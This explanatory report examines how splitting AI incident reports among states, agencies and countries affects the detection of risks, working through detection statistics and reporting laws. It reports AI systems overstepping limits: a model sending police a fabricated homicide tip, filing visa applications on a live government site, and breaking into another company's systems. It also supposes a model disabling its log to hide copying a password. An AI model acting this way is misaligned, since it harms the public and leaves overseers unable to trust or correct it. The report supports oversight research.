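# How splitting AI incident reports across states, agencies and countries affects the detection of new risks

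## Who receives reports of AI failures, and what a safety signal is

AI incident reporting means telling a developer, an authority or the public that an AI system has failed or done harm, so that someone can correct the fault and watch for it elsewhere. No one body receives all these reports. California, New York and Illinois each have a law on the most powerful AI models that includes incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by the think tank AEI. Under the European Union's AI Act, reports go to national regulators, and in October 2026 three US federal agencies asked developers to notify the government voluntarily. Police forces, courts, newspapers, crowdsourced databases and the complaint desks of AI companies receive other accounts of the same failures.

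A new danger may first appear as a few unusual incidents scattered across the files of organizations that don't know of one another. How much warning is lost depends on what information each one holds and on a few terms that they use differently.

### What counts as an incident

An AI incident usually means an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that did no harm but could easily have done so. Two widely used definitions differ on whether to include them.

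The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "incident" only for events that have caused harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these but has not is an "AI hazard".

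The AI Incident Database, a public archive of press accounts and other documents, has a broader scope. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on every fact. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

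One real event would probably be classified differently under these definitions. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, which its developer Anthropic was testing on randomly selected webpages, sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police said they had flagged the tip as spam and had not passed it on for investigation, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). For the database this is probably an incident, because the police, not the model, stopped the false lead. For the OECD it is probably a hazard, unless wasting police time counts as harm.

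*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US agencies for standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cyber security (CISA), introduces a third vocabulary. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside is affected. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, so it is arguable whether the tip crossed a limit. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss" as an event that risked becoming a control incident. Because a control incident may hurt nobody, a control near-miss can be two steps away from harm, one step further than a near miss as the database defines it.

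### Signals, counts and denominators

The term "safety signal" comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects after they go on sale. *Safety signal*, a glossary entry from the European Medicines Agency, describes it as information on an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that warrants further investigation. Under the EU rules in *Minimum requirements for the monitoring of data in the Eudravigilance database*, the suspected link must also be judged "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". *What is a signal?*, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization's global database of suspected side effects, calls a signal "essentially only a hypothesis" that typically rests on more than one report. Applied to AI, the term means information that suggests a new or growing risk strongly enough to justify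 investigation but without yet proving it.

A single report can sometimes be alarming by itself. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security evaluation. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. One event was enough to start the search because anyone who read about it could see what had gone wrong. In such a case, splitting reports among many offices does little to hinder detection, provided one capable reader gets the report and tells the others. It hinders detection far more when each event looks minor and only the repetition is worrying.

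Someone has to count failures to notice that they are repeating, but a count means little without a denominator, the amount of use or exposure. Suppose an AI agent sends 12 false reports over one million tasks in the spring, and 24 over four million tasks in the autumn. The count has doubled, but the rate has halved from 12 per million tasks to 6. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), incident reports without this information will probably lead people to think that AI is becoming more hazardous when it is becoming more common. The company that sells the agent knows how many tasks it ran, but a city office that received two of the false reports has no way of finding out.

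The number of incidents also depends on how the record-keeper defines one. Atherton and McGregor distinguish a report, which is one source document, from an incident, which is the event behind it, so ten newspaper stories about one false complaint count as one incident. A later event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms enters the database as a distinct "variant". Other record-keepers may choose differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many separate deployments. Two authorities that answer these questions differently could record 1 incident and 24 incidents for the same autumn.

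### One failure in several hands

Suppose a California company trains a model, and a second firm builds it into an agent that handles paperwork for landlords. When a city's repair-request form fails to load, a fault makes the agent look for another official form that will accept a submission and invent answers for the required fields. In Ohio, it falsely reports a smell of gas to a fire department. In New York State, it reports food poisoning at a restaurant in a client's building. In the Netherlands, it reports a chemical spill to the environmental regulator.

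The developer has the best records but little reason to look at them, because the logs show each submission as a completed task. Automated monitors might catch some of these failures, but Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The landlord notices that a repair request never arrived and sends it again by hand. The restaurant owner loses a day's business to an inspection and does not know that software wrote the complaint. The health inspectors close the file as unfounded. The state office that takes reports from AI developers receives none, because a lost day's business does not meet its reporting threshold, the conditions under which the law requires a report.

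Months later, the developer voluntarily sends a federal agency a note about a different customer. The Dutch regulator knows there was no spill but is unaware of what happened in Ohio. If the restaurant owner sues, a court may obtain the agent's logs and then seal them. A local journalist reports the nonexistent gas leak as a prank.

Real cases come close to this. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department site in May and August. The model had been given a practice copy of a US government form and went to the live site after the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this case and the Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic detected in late September and told the police about in early October. Both times, Anthropic informed the office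 that already had the submission on file.

A developer can do that for its own model, but no one can do it when a failure affects several developers' models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every reporting duty in its sample requires one actor to report only on what that actor controls. None requires anyone to combine the reports, so a harm visible only in the aggregate "has no addressee".

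Pooling means bringing reports from several bodies together so that someone can analyse them as one set. Where the holders cannot release their files, federated analysis may be a substitute. Each holder runs the same query on its own data, such as a search for unfounded complaints that arrived by web form from a business account since March, and shares only the result. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, uses "federated" differently, to describe a framework in which one central authority sets minimum requirements for everybody.

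### Four ways to lose a signal

In the landlord case, the warning can be lost at four points. An event may go unreported, or a report may reach a body that cannot recognise its significance. The recipient may also record it in terms that nobody can match with other records, or hold it under rules that forbid sharing it. Divided jurisdiction, in which separate authorities each cover one territory or subject, contributes to all four problems, but to very different degrees.

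Most of the unreported events would stay unreported even under a single authority. Medicine has had established reporting systems for decades, yet a review of 37 studies from 12 countries found that a median of 94% of events never reached them, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. Severe reactions also go unreported, even where a national programme exists. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* reports that Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, over six years, and that 4% of them reached the national monitoring programme. With AI, some incidents also go unreported because the reporting threshold is high. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. A single national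 law with the same threshold would not have required a report either.

Splitting reports among recipients does make this loss somewhat worse. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions in the middle-power survey impose no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, found that people who want to report voluntarily often do not know where to go. But merging the recipients would arguably lose more reports than it gained. A company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes to the body that sets fines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) concludes from nine safety-critical industries that learning from incidents and punishing them may need separate systems. US aviation separates them, since the regulator handed its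 voluntary reporting scheme to NASA, which has no power over airlines. Wei and Heim also point out that information about AI harms, like information about pesticide harms, is likely to be scattered among many kinds of people, and that several channels, each aimed at one group, can collect more of it than one.

Recipients fail to recognise reports of AI failures for two reasons, and a single authority would remove only one. The first is that reports go to bodies without the expertise to recognise them. The Philadelphia police had the false tip for more than two months and took it for spam. They would have received it under any arrangement of AI regulators, because people send homicide tips to the police, just as they will go on reporting gas leaks to fire departments. A central AI office might have the expertise those bodies lack, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns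 that regulators already face potential overload as the volume of reports grows, and centralising the reports would do little to relieve it. The second reason is that the recipient has too few reports to compare. A single false report of a gas leak looks like a prank, but four with the same phrasing suggest a fault in a product. Dividing reports among countries, states or two departments in the same city hall causes this part of the loss.

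Incident records don't match mostly because different bodies collect them. The forms that Longpre and colleagues compared have between 7 and 53 fields, and their categories of flaws and harms don't map onto one another. Most have a field only for the model's name, or leave the rest to free text, although a developer tracing a fault needs to know the version, where it was used and how the user accessed it. CSET warned in 2024 that relying on state initiatives or sector rules would probably yield data too uneven to aggregate. A single authority could prescribe one form but could not make everyone fill it in the same way. The AI Incident Database is a single organisation, yet it hosts several classification schemes on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of these schemes covers the full database. An AI regulator's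 form would also not change the fire department's form, which has no box to record that something was written by software.

Rules that stop the recipient of a report from passing it to another authority, a company or the public cause the most difficulty where there are several authorities. States hold frontier developers' safety reports in confidence and need a secure channel to exchange them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using a platform that financial regulators already use. A single national recipient would not need such a channel, but it would still have reason to keep reports confidential. Hoefer observes that a candid report, which sets out what failed and when the company knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next failure. A single authority would therefore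 still have to decide what it could tell rival developers whose models might share the flaw. According to Longpre and colleagues, recipients do not currently pass on flaw reports by default, and a person who finds a flaw common to many models has to notify each developer in turn. Even with a single American authority, the report of the imaginary spill would remain in the Netherlands, under Dutch and European rules.

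## What statistics says about dividing reports of a rare harm

When several authorities each receive a share of the reports about one fault, none of them may receive enough to notice it. Probability theory can be used to calculate how much dividing the reports lowers the chance of detection. The result depends heavily on how many reports each authority waits for before it investigates, and on how often such reports arrive when nothing new is wrong.

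### Why small counts hide a rare harm

Take again the imaginary agent that files false complaints with public offices. Suppose that offices across a country receive 0.6 complaints of this kind a year on average even without a faulty product, because people play pranks and make mistakes. If the reports arise independently of one another and at a steady average rate, their yearly number follows the Poisson distribution. With an average of λ reports a year, the probability of exactly k reports is

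e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). An average of 0.6 means no reports in 55% of years, one in 33%, two in 10%, and three or more in 2.3%.

Suppose a software update introduces the fault, and the average rises to 6 reports a year. A national body that investigates once it has three reports in a year now has a 94% chance of getting them, which is its detection probability. Its false-alarm probability, the chance of getting at least three reports in a year without the fault, is 2.3%. Both depend on the alarm threshold, the number of reports that starts an investigation. With a threshold of two, the body would detect the fault 98% of the time but raise a false alarm in 12% of years without the fault.

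A tenfold rise is fairly easy to detect. If the fault had only doubled the average number of reports, from 0.6 to 1.2, the national body would have had a 12% chance of receiving at least three, even if every report had gone to it.

A 2.3% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when an authority watches for many kinds of failure at once. Suppose it watches for 1,000, and five of them become ten times as common this year. It will probably detect four or all five, and chance will add about 23 false alarms, so roughly one investigation in six will find a real increase. In practice, the share of useful alarms can be much lower. Pinheiro, Candore and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithm to detect unexpected increases in frequency of reports*, tested an alarm for sudden rises in monthly reports about medicines against 13 past problems, such as contaminated batches. It detected eight of them,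 but at best 1.29% of its alarms concerned one of the 13. Raising the minimum number of reports needed for an alarm from three to five had increased that share from 1.03% without losing any of the eight detections. Some of the other alarms may have pointed to real problems outside the list.

### Dividing the reports among six offices

Suppose six regional offices replace the national body, and each receives a sixth of the reports. In the year of the fault, each office expects one report and has an 8% chance of getting three or more. The chance that at least one of the six gets three or more is 1 − (1 − 0.08)^6, or 39%. Anguluri, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Centralized Versus Decentralized Detection of Attacks in Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, give the general formula for independent local detectors. The chance that at least one raises an alarm is 1 minus the product of each detector's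 chance of not raising one. The same formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm.

Most of the fall in detection from 94% to 39% occurs because the six offices kept the national rule of investigating after three reports, which is a much stricter test for a small office. In an ordinary year each office expects 0.1 reports, and the chance of a false alarm, with any of the six reaching three reports, is about 0.1%, compared with 2.3% for the national body. If each office investigates after two reports instead, false alarms return to about the national level and detection recovers most of its loss.

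| Who counts | Alarm threshold | False alarm in an ordinary year | Detection in the year of the fault | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national body | 3 reports | 2.3% | 94% | 6 months |
| Six offices | 3 reports each | 0.1% | 39% | 14½ months |
| Six offices | 2 reports each | 2.8% | 84% | 7½ months |

The last column measures time from the day the fault appears and assumes that the offices keep adding up reports instead of starting afresh each January. The unsuitable rule delays the warning by about seven months, and the division alone delays it by about six weeks. The split appears to reduce detection by 55 percentage points, but a better rule recovers 45 of them.

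Real offices might not adopt the better rule, because each would have to know that it sees only a sixth of the reports and treat two odd complaints as grounds for an investigation. An office that watched for 1,000 kinds of failure under this rule would investigate about five false alarms a year. Six offices would have about 28 in total, slightly more than the national body's 23, but each office would need somebody able to investigate them.

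In this example, persuading more people to report improves detection nearly as much as merging the offices. If twice as many of the events were reported, the six separate offices would detect the fault 90% of the time with the old three-report rule, and false alarms would stay below 1%. Merging the offices instead would detect it 94% of the time.

Food poisoning provides real examples of this. In April 2018, PulseNet, the US network in which laboratories compare the genetic patterns of bacteria from patients, notified federal epidemiologists of 12 infections with one type of *Salmonella* (*Multistate outbreak of Salmonella Mbandaka infections linked to sweetened puffed wheat cereal*). The patients lived in 11 states, so no state had more than two cases and none could have reached a threshold of three. Pooling doesn't guarantee speed, however. *Governance and One Health*, a study of how federalism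 affects outbreak detection, describes two other outbreaks that PulseNet identified only after a significant lag from the first symptoms.

### What an absence of reports can show

If an office has received no reports of harm from a product, how far it can conclude that the product is safe depends on the number of uses. If each use has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of n uses without harm is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate consistent with no harm in n uses at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact limit, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Under the resulting "rule of three", if there are no events in n uses, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

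If the agent completes 30,000 tasks without a false complaint, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If six offices each see an equal share of those tasks, each office sees only 5,000 and can exclude only rates above 6 in 10,000. The offices would therefore learn something by combining their figures, even though none of them has seen a false complaint.

The rule works only if somebody would have noticed the harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies must use it to estimate the frequency of a side effect that no patient had in their trials. Regulatory guidance advises them not to use the rate of voluntary reports instead. The rule can overstate the risk, since a small trial with no cases can't exclude a frequency much higher than the true one. Voluntary reports can make a harm seem rarer than it is. If people report only 6%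 of events, which is the median in medicine, then having no reports in 30,000 tasks is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 600.

### When similar reports are common anyway

Lowering the local alarm threshold works less well if reports of the same kind arrive even when there is no fault. Suppose these reports normally average 6 a year and a fault doubles the average to 12. A national body with a threshold of 11 reports a year has a 65% chance of detecting the change that year. If the reports are split evenly among six offices, each office averages two in the year of the fault. With a local threshold of five, the chance that at least one office detects the change is 28%.

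Part of this gap again arises because the national body is less cautious, raising false alarms in 4.3% of ordinary years compared with 2.2% for the offices. If the national body waits for 12 reports, its false alarm rate falls to 2.0% and its detection rate to 54%, which is still about twice that of the offices. The offices could reach a detection rate of 60% by lowering their thresholds to four reports, but they would then raise a false alarm in 11% of ordinary years. The national body could reach 76% with false alarms in only 8% of ordinary years.

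Random variation in a Poisson count grows only with the square root of the average. Six extra reports on a national average of 6 are therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above it, while one extra report on a local average of 1 is only one standard deviation above, which often happens by chance. When background reports are much rarer, even two similar reports in one office are unlikely to be a coincidence. Splitting reports therefore hinders detection more when a new fault resembles something people already report, such as spam or a prank, than when it looks like nothing seen before.

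A second *Salmonella* outbreak had a similar background rate. According to *Multistate outbreak of Salmonella Poona infections associated with imported cucumbers, 2015–2016*, the responsible strain ordinarily caused about five reported illnesses a month in the United States in summer and one a month in winter. Five a month is roughly one case per state every ten months. In August 2015, PulseNet detected 18 matching infections in 13 states. Recognizing that 18 was too many required both the national total and the national history for that season.

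These figures make every arrangement look better than it would be in practice, because real reports tend to come in clusters. Pinheiro and colleagues note that monthly counts in drug-safety databases usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, so they used a negative binomial distribution instead. If the variance of the national count were twice its average of 6, a threshold of 12 would cause false alarms in 7% of ordinary years instead of 2%. To bring that back to 2%, the national body would have to raise its threshold to 15 reports.

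### When pooling misleads

These figures assume that reports of the fault are spread evenly across the regions. If only landlords in one region buy the faulty agent, that region's office expects seven reports, one ordinary and six new, while the other five offices still expect one each. With thresholds of five, the chance that at least one office raises an alarm is 83%. The national body's chance stays at 54%, because it sees only the total, which still rises from an average of 6 to 12. If the extra reports are split equally between two regions, the offices' chance is 61%, still higher than the national body's. If they are split equally among three or more, the national body is more likely to raise an alarm.

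Jones and Kulldorff (2012), in *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection*, studied this dilution with simulated clusters of lung illness in Tennessee. They warn that replacing patients' addresses with postcode areas or counties protects privacy but can mask small areas of high risk. Anguluri and colleagues found a similar reversal in a model of an electricity grid with three areas. They compared one central detector with three local ones, holding false alarms at 5% in both cases. The central detector did better with 100 seconds of measurements, but with 125 seconds the local detectors did better against attacks up to a certain strength. A central detector has more data but must also allow for many more kinds of disturbance, so it needs a higher threshold, which a weak local attack may not reach.

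Both results are compatible with pooling reports, provided the pooled records still show where each one came from. A national body can then check both the national total and the six regional counts. In the example, running both checks would raise its false alarms to about 4% at most. American food-poisoning surveillance works with several sources in this way. *Investigations of Possible Multistate Outbreaks* lists three from which federal epidemiologists learned of possible outbreaks in 2016: PulseNet, state and local health departments, and the federal food regulators. Pooling causes problems when a contributor removes the place, the date or the customer before handing over the report. *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection* notes that health agencies sometimes deliberately degrade data in this way to protect privacy.

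Duplicate reports cause a different problem by triggering false alarms. Suppose that every false complaint reaches the national pool twice, once from the office that received it and once from the developer. Two events then produce four reports, which exceeds the alarm threshold of three. In the first example, this raises the false-alarm probability from 2.3% to 12%. If staff respond by raising the threshold, they will miss real faults that nobody reported twice.

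Pooling reports routinely produces duplicates. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) examined 2,297 reports from 12 safety reviews at the US drug regulator and classified 39% as duplicates. They used a convenience sample, so the share may not hold for the whole database. Other regulators' databases were the source of 42% of the duplicates, compared with 11% of the remaining reports. Copies of the same case often differed. They agreed on all seven details that the researchers compared, which included the patient's age and the suspected drugs, in only 16% of the sets of duplicates.

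Software can find some of these copies. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the World Health Organization's global database. Of the pairs of reports it marked as duplicates, 54% were true duplicates for drugs and 92% for vaccines. Its predecessor had raised too many false matches for countries whose reporting differed from the world average. Barrett and colleagues also caution that very similar reports can describe different patients, for instance after a mass vaccination campaign. This problem would be worse for AI incidents. One faulty agent may write the same sentence to four fire departments, and software that treats near-identical text as duplication would delete the repetition that should cause concern.

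Offices also differ in how they collect reports. If one of the six introduces an easy web form and its average rises from one report to four, the national average goes from 6 to 9 with no change in the harm. The national body, which raises an alarm at 12 reports, now has a 20% chance of a false alarm. The local office may raise one too, but its staff know about the form. Combining data from places that differ can also hide a danger's true size. In 2021, researchers in Denmark and Norway found about 20 times the expected number of cases of a rare clot in the brain's veins after the AstraZeneca vaccine. *First dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2 COVID-19 vaccinations and cerebral venous sinus thrombosis* reports a ratio of 7.7 from an analysis of drug-safety data for the whole European Economic Area, which includes both countries. The methods differed and the margins of error overlap, so dilution is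 only one possible explanation for the gap, and both figures were high enough to warrant attention.

Finally, pooling reports may group unrelated events. *Escherichia coli O157 Cluster Evaluation* describes infections in several US states that looked identical under the standard laboratory test. Investigators interviewed patients, suspected ground beef and twice tried to trace it to a supplier, without finding a common source. A second test showed that the patients belonged to several small, separate clusters. A central AI office that matched incidents only by the name of the model could easily repeat this mistake, because millions of people use the same model for unrelated purposes.

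### Estimating the events that no list contains

Separate lists have one advantage over a single merged list, because researchers can use the overlap between them to estimate how many events are missing from all of them. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark some animals, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch.

Suppose a state office has records of 30 false complaints by AI agents, a press archive has records of 20, and 10 appear in both. The archive contains a third of the office's cases. If it also contains a third of all cases, the total is 60. The two lists together hold 40 different cases, so 20 are missing from both. The number missing is bc/a in the notation of *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines*, where a is the number of cases in both lists and b and c are the numbers in each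 list alone. In this example, that is 20 × 10 ÷ 10 = 20.

Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, used the method to estimate how many people US police killed in 2015. They compared official death records with a list that *The Guardian* had compiled from news reports. They found 487 deaths in both sources, 599 only in the newspaper's list and 36 only in the official records. By the formula, an estimated 44 deaths (599 × 36 ÷ 487) were in neither. The official records included fewer than half of the estimated total of 1,166.

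*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four conditions for such an estimate. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match cases reliably, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of entering each list. Lists are independent when a case in one is no more likely than any other case to be in the second. Feldman and colleagues doubted that their lists were fully independent, because journalists and coroners both depend on information from the police.

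Suppose the 60 false complaints in the small example are only the conspicuous ones, and another 60 are so dull that no official or journalist would ever record them. The lists still contain 30 and 20 cases with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 60, but the true number is now 120. The estimate is too low when the same events tend to enter both lists, and too high when events in one list tend to stay out of the other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, because two alone can't show whether they depend on each other. In the Bohol study, researchers merged two official sources that relied on each other and compared the result with church records.

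The conditions are hard to meet for AI incidents. Public incident databases rely on media coverage, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out, so two of them will tend to contain the same newsworthy events and lack the same obscure ones. Matching incidents between databases is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and found that the two define incidents differently and sometimes record a cluster of events or a general story instead of a single incident. The method can also fail for government offices with separate territories. If Ohio and the Netherlands never receive reports of the same event, the overlap is zero and the formula requires division by zero.

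An experiment with AI agents suggests that an incident register compiled from press reports would gain more from comparison with, say, insurance claims than with a second press archive. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed agents' work while deliberately interrupting two logs of their actions, then estimated how many actions neither log had recorded. When the estimate also used the state in which the agents had left the system, its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, or in 269 of 300 if the 23 runs that Theodoro set aside count as failures. With the two logs alone, it did so in 10 of the 277, because the same outages had removed records from both. In an earlier test with simulated losses, matching records by what the action did instead of by an exact identifier cut the success rate from 95% to 40% in one of two settings, and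 nothing in the output revealed the failure.

### What a single detailed report can do

Every calculation so far counts all reports equally, but some carry much more information than others. Suppose a restaurant owner obtains the agent's log, which shows the agent inventing the symptoms, and sends it to the health department. Without a faulty agent, such a report would arise perhaps once in a hundred years, so an authority could investigate after a single one and have a false alarm in only 1% of years.

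If one report is enough to raise an alarm, dividing the reports among offices does not change the chance of an alarm. When six offices each expect one such report in the year of the fault, the chance that at least one of them receives a report is 99.8%, the same as for a national body that expects six. The break-in at Hugging Face was close to this case.

Probability theory cannot establish that a report is of this kind. Any event is unique if described in enough detail, so a description that matches no other report proves little. *Thrombocytopenia and Intracranial Venous Sinus Thrombosis after “COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca” Exposure* describes three women, aged 22, 36 and 46, who developed clots in the veins of the brain within about two and a half weeks of vaccination. Its title pairs the clots with a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help to form them. Seeing why that combination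 is odd takes medical knowledge that a clerk counting headaches does not have. For the false complaints, it takes people who understand how agents behave when a web form fails, and few health departments employ any.

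## Which events the law requires to be reported, and to whom

A single detailed log can be enough to alert people to a danger, but only if it reaches someone who understands it, and in most of the United States nobody is required to pass it on. No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it. Such a duty usually depends on whether the incident involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for the company's sector.

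State, European and Chinese laws fill part of this gap. They name different recipients and set deadlines from one hour to 15 days, but which events they cover matters more for early warning. Most apply only after an injury or a major breakdown. Events this serious would usually become known even if the reports were split among many offices. Small, repeated failures are the hardest to detect when reports are divided, but most of them fall below the reporting thresholds, so there is often no official report to pool.

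### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 share the category. In California's definition it covers four kinds of event:

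- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

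A catastrophic risk is legally defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the routes to such a disaster that count in New York. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human supervision, launch a cyberattack or do something that would be a crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

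Three of the four kinds of event require harm that has already happened. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer need not report the theft under the first heading, even though the thieves could misuse the model for years. The second heading presumably covers a cyberattack that kills 60 people, but it is less clear whether it covers one that kills one person and could easily have killed 60. The third heading also depends on injury, and California's officials concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold.

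Only the fourth kind can give a warning before anyone is hurt. Suppose a model on a routine coding job switches off its own activity log to hide that it has copied a password. The developer alone must decide, before any official knows about the event, whether it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe or only a bug in one product. The imaginary agent that sends false complaints to fire departments would not qualify, because it misleads public offices and not its developer, who could read what it did in the logs.

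The definition of a frontier developer excludes other events. Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, tools and the setting in which people use them. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the developer generally can't observe such an incident, so it has nothing to report. The firms that build agents on these models can observe it, but the New York law does not cover them. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties along the whole supply chain.

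### What three states will receive

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on the legal database Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority suited to the nature of the incident, which may be a police force, within 24 hours. The most urgent warnings can therefore go first to an agency that knows little about AI, and Cal OES may receive its own report two weeks later.

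The statute requires only four items in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. It does not require the model's version or the amount of use, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. Cal OES could presumably ask for both. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

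Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs them to the same portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could legally leave a restaurant owner's account of a false complaint unread. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also use the portal to submit summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries could give the office some notice of a danger before it causes an incident.

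New York allows 72 hours, and the period starts earlier than in California. According to Bot Mutiny, it starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that establish a reasonable belief that it has. If engineers find strong evidence on 1 March 2027 that a model caused a death, and confirm it on 10 March, New York's deadline is 4 March. If "discovering" an incident in California means confirming it, California's deadline is 25 March, three weeks later. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

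In New York, reports go to the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). It opened its portal on 10 November 2026 so that large frontier developers could register by 1 January. The state can seek up to $1 million from these developers for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these penalties. Matias and Zhang think the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports cheaper to file.

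SB 53 covers "any critical safety incident pertaining to" a developer's frontier models and does not limit the duty to incidents in California, so a death in Lyon is as reportable to the state as a death in Los Angeles. If New York and Illinois apply their laws in the same way, each state will receive a report of every qualifying incident from every developer that all three laws cover. The three sets of reports would then be nearly identical, and an analyst who combined them would have more trouble with duplicates than with missing cases. A state would still lack an incident that a developer judged reportable only under another state's law.

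### Two duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The high-risk category includes AI for sorting job applicants, deciding who receives public benefits and controlling parts of critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it or sells it under its own name, must report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. These authorities check whether products on sale comply with EU law.

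A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Because of the last category, a provider may have to report that its recruitment system rejects women because of their sex, even if nobody has been physically injured. The American state laws have no equivalent category.

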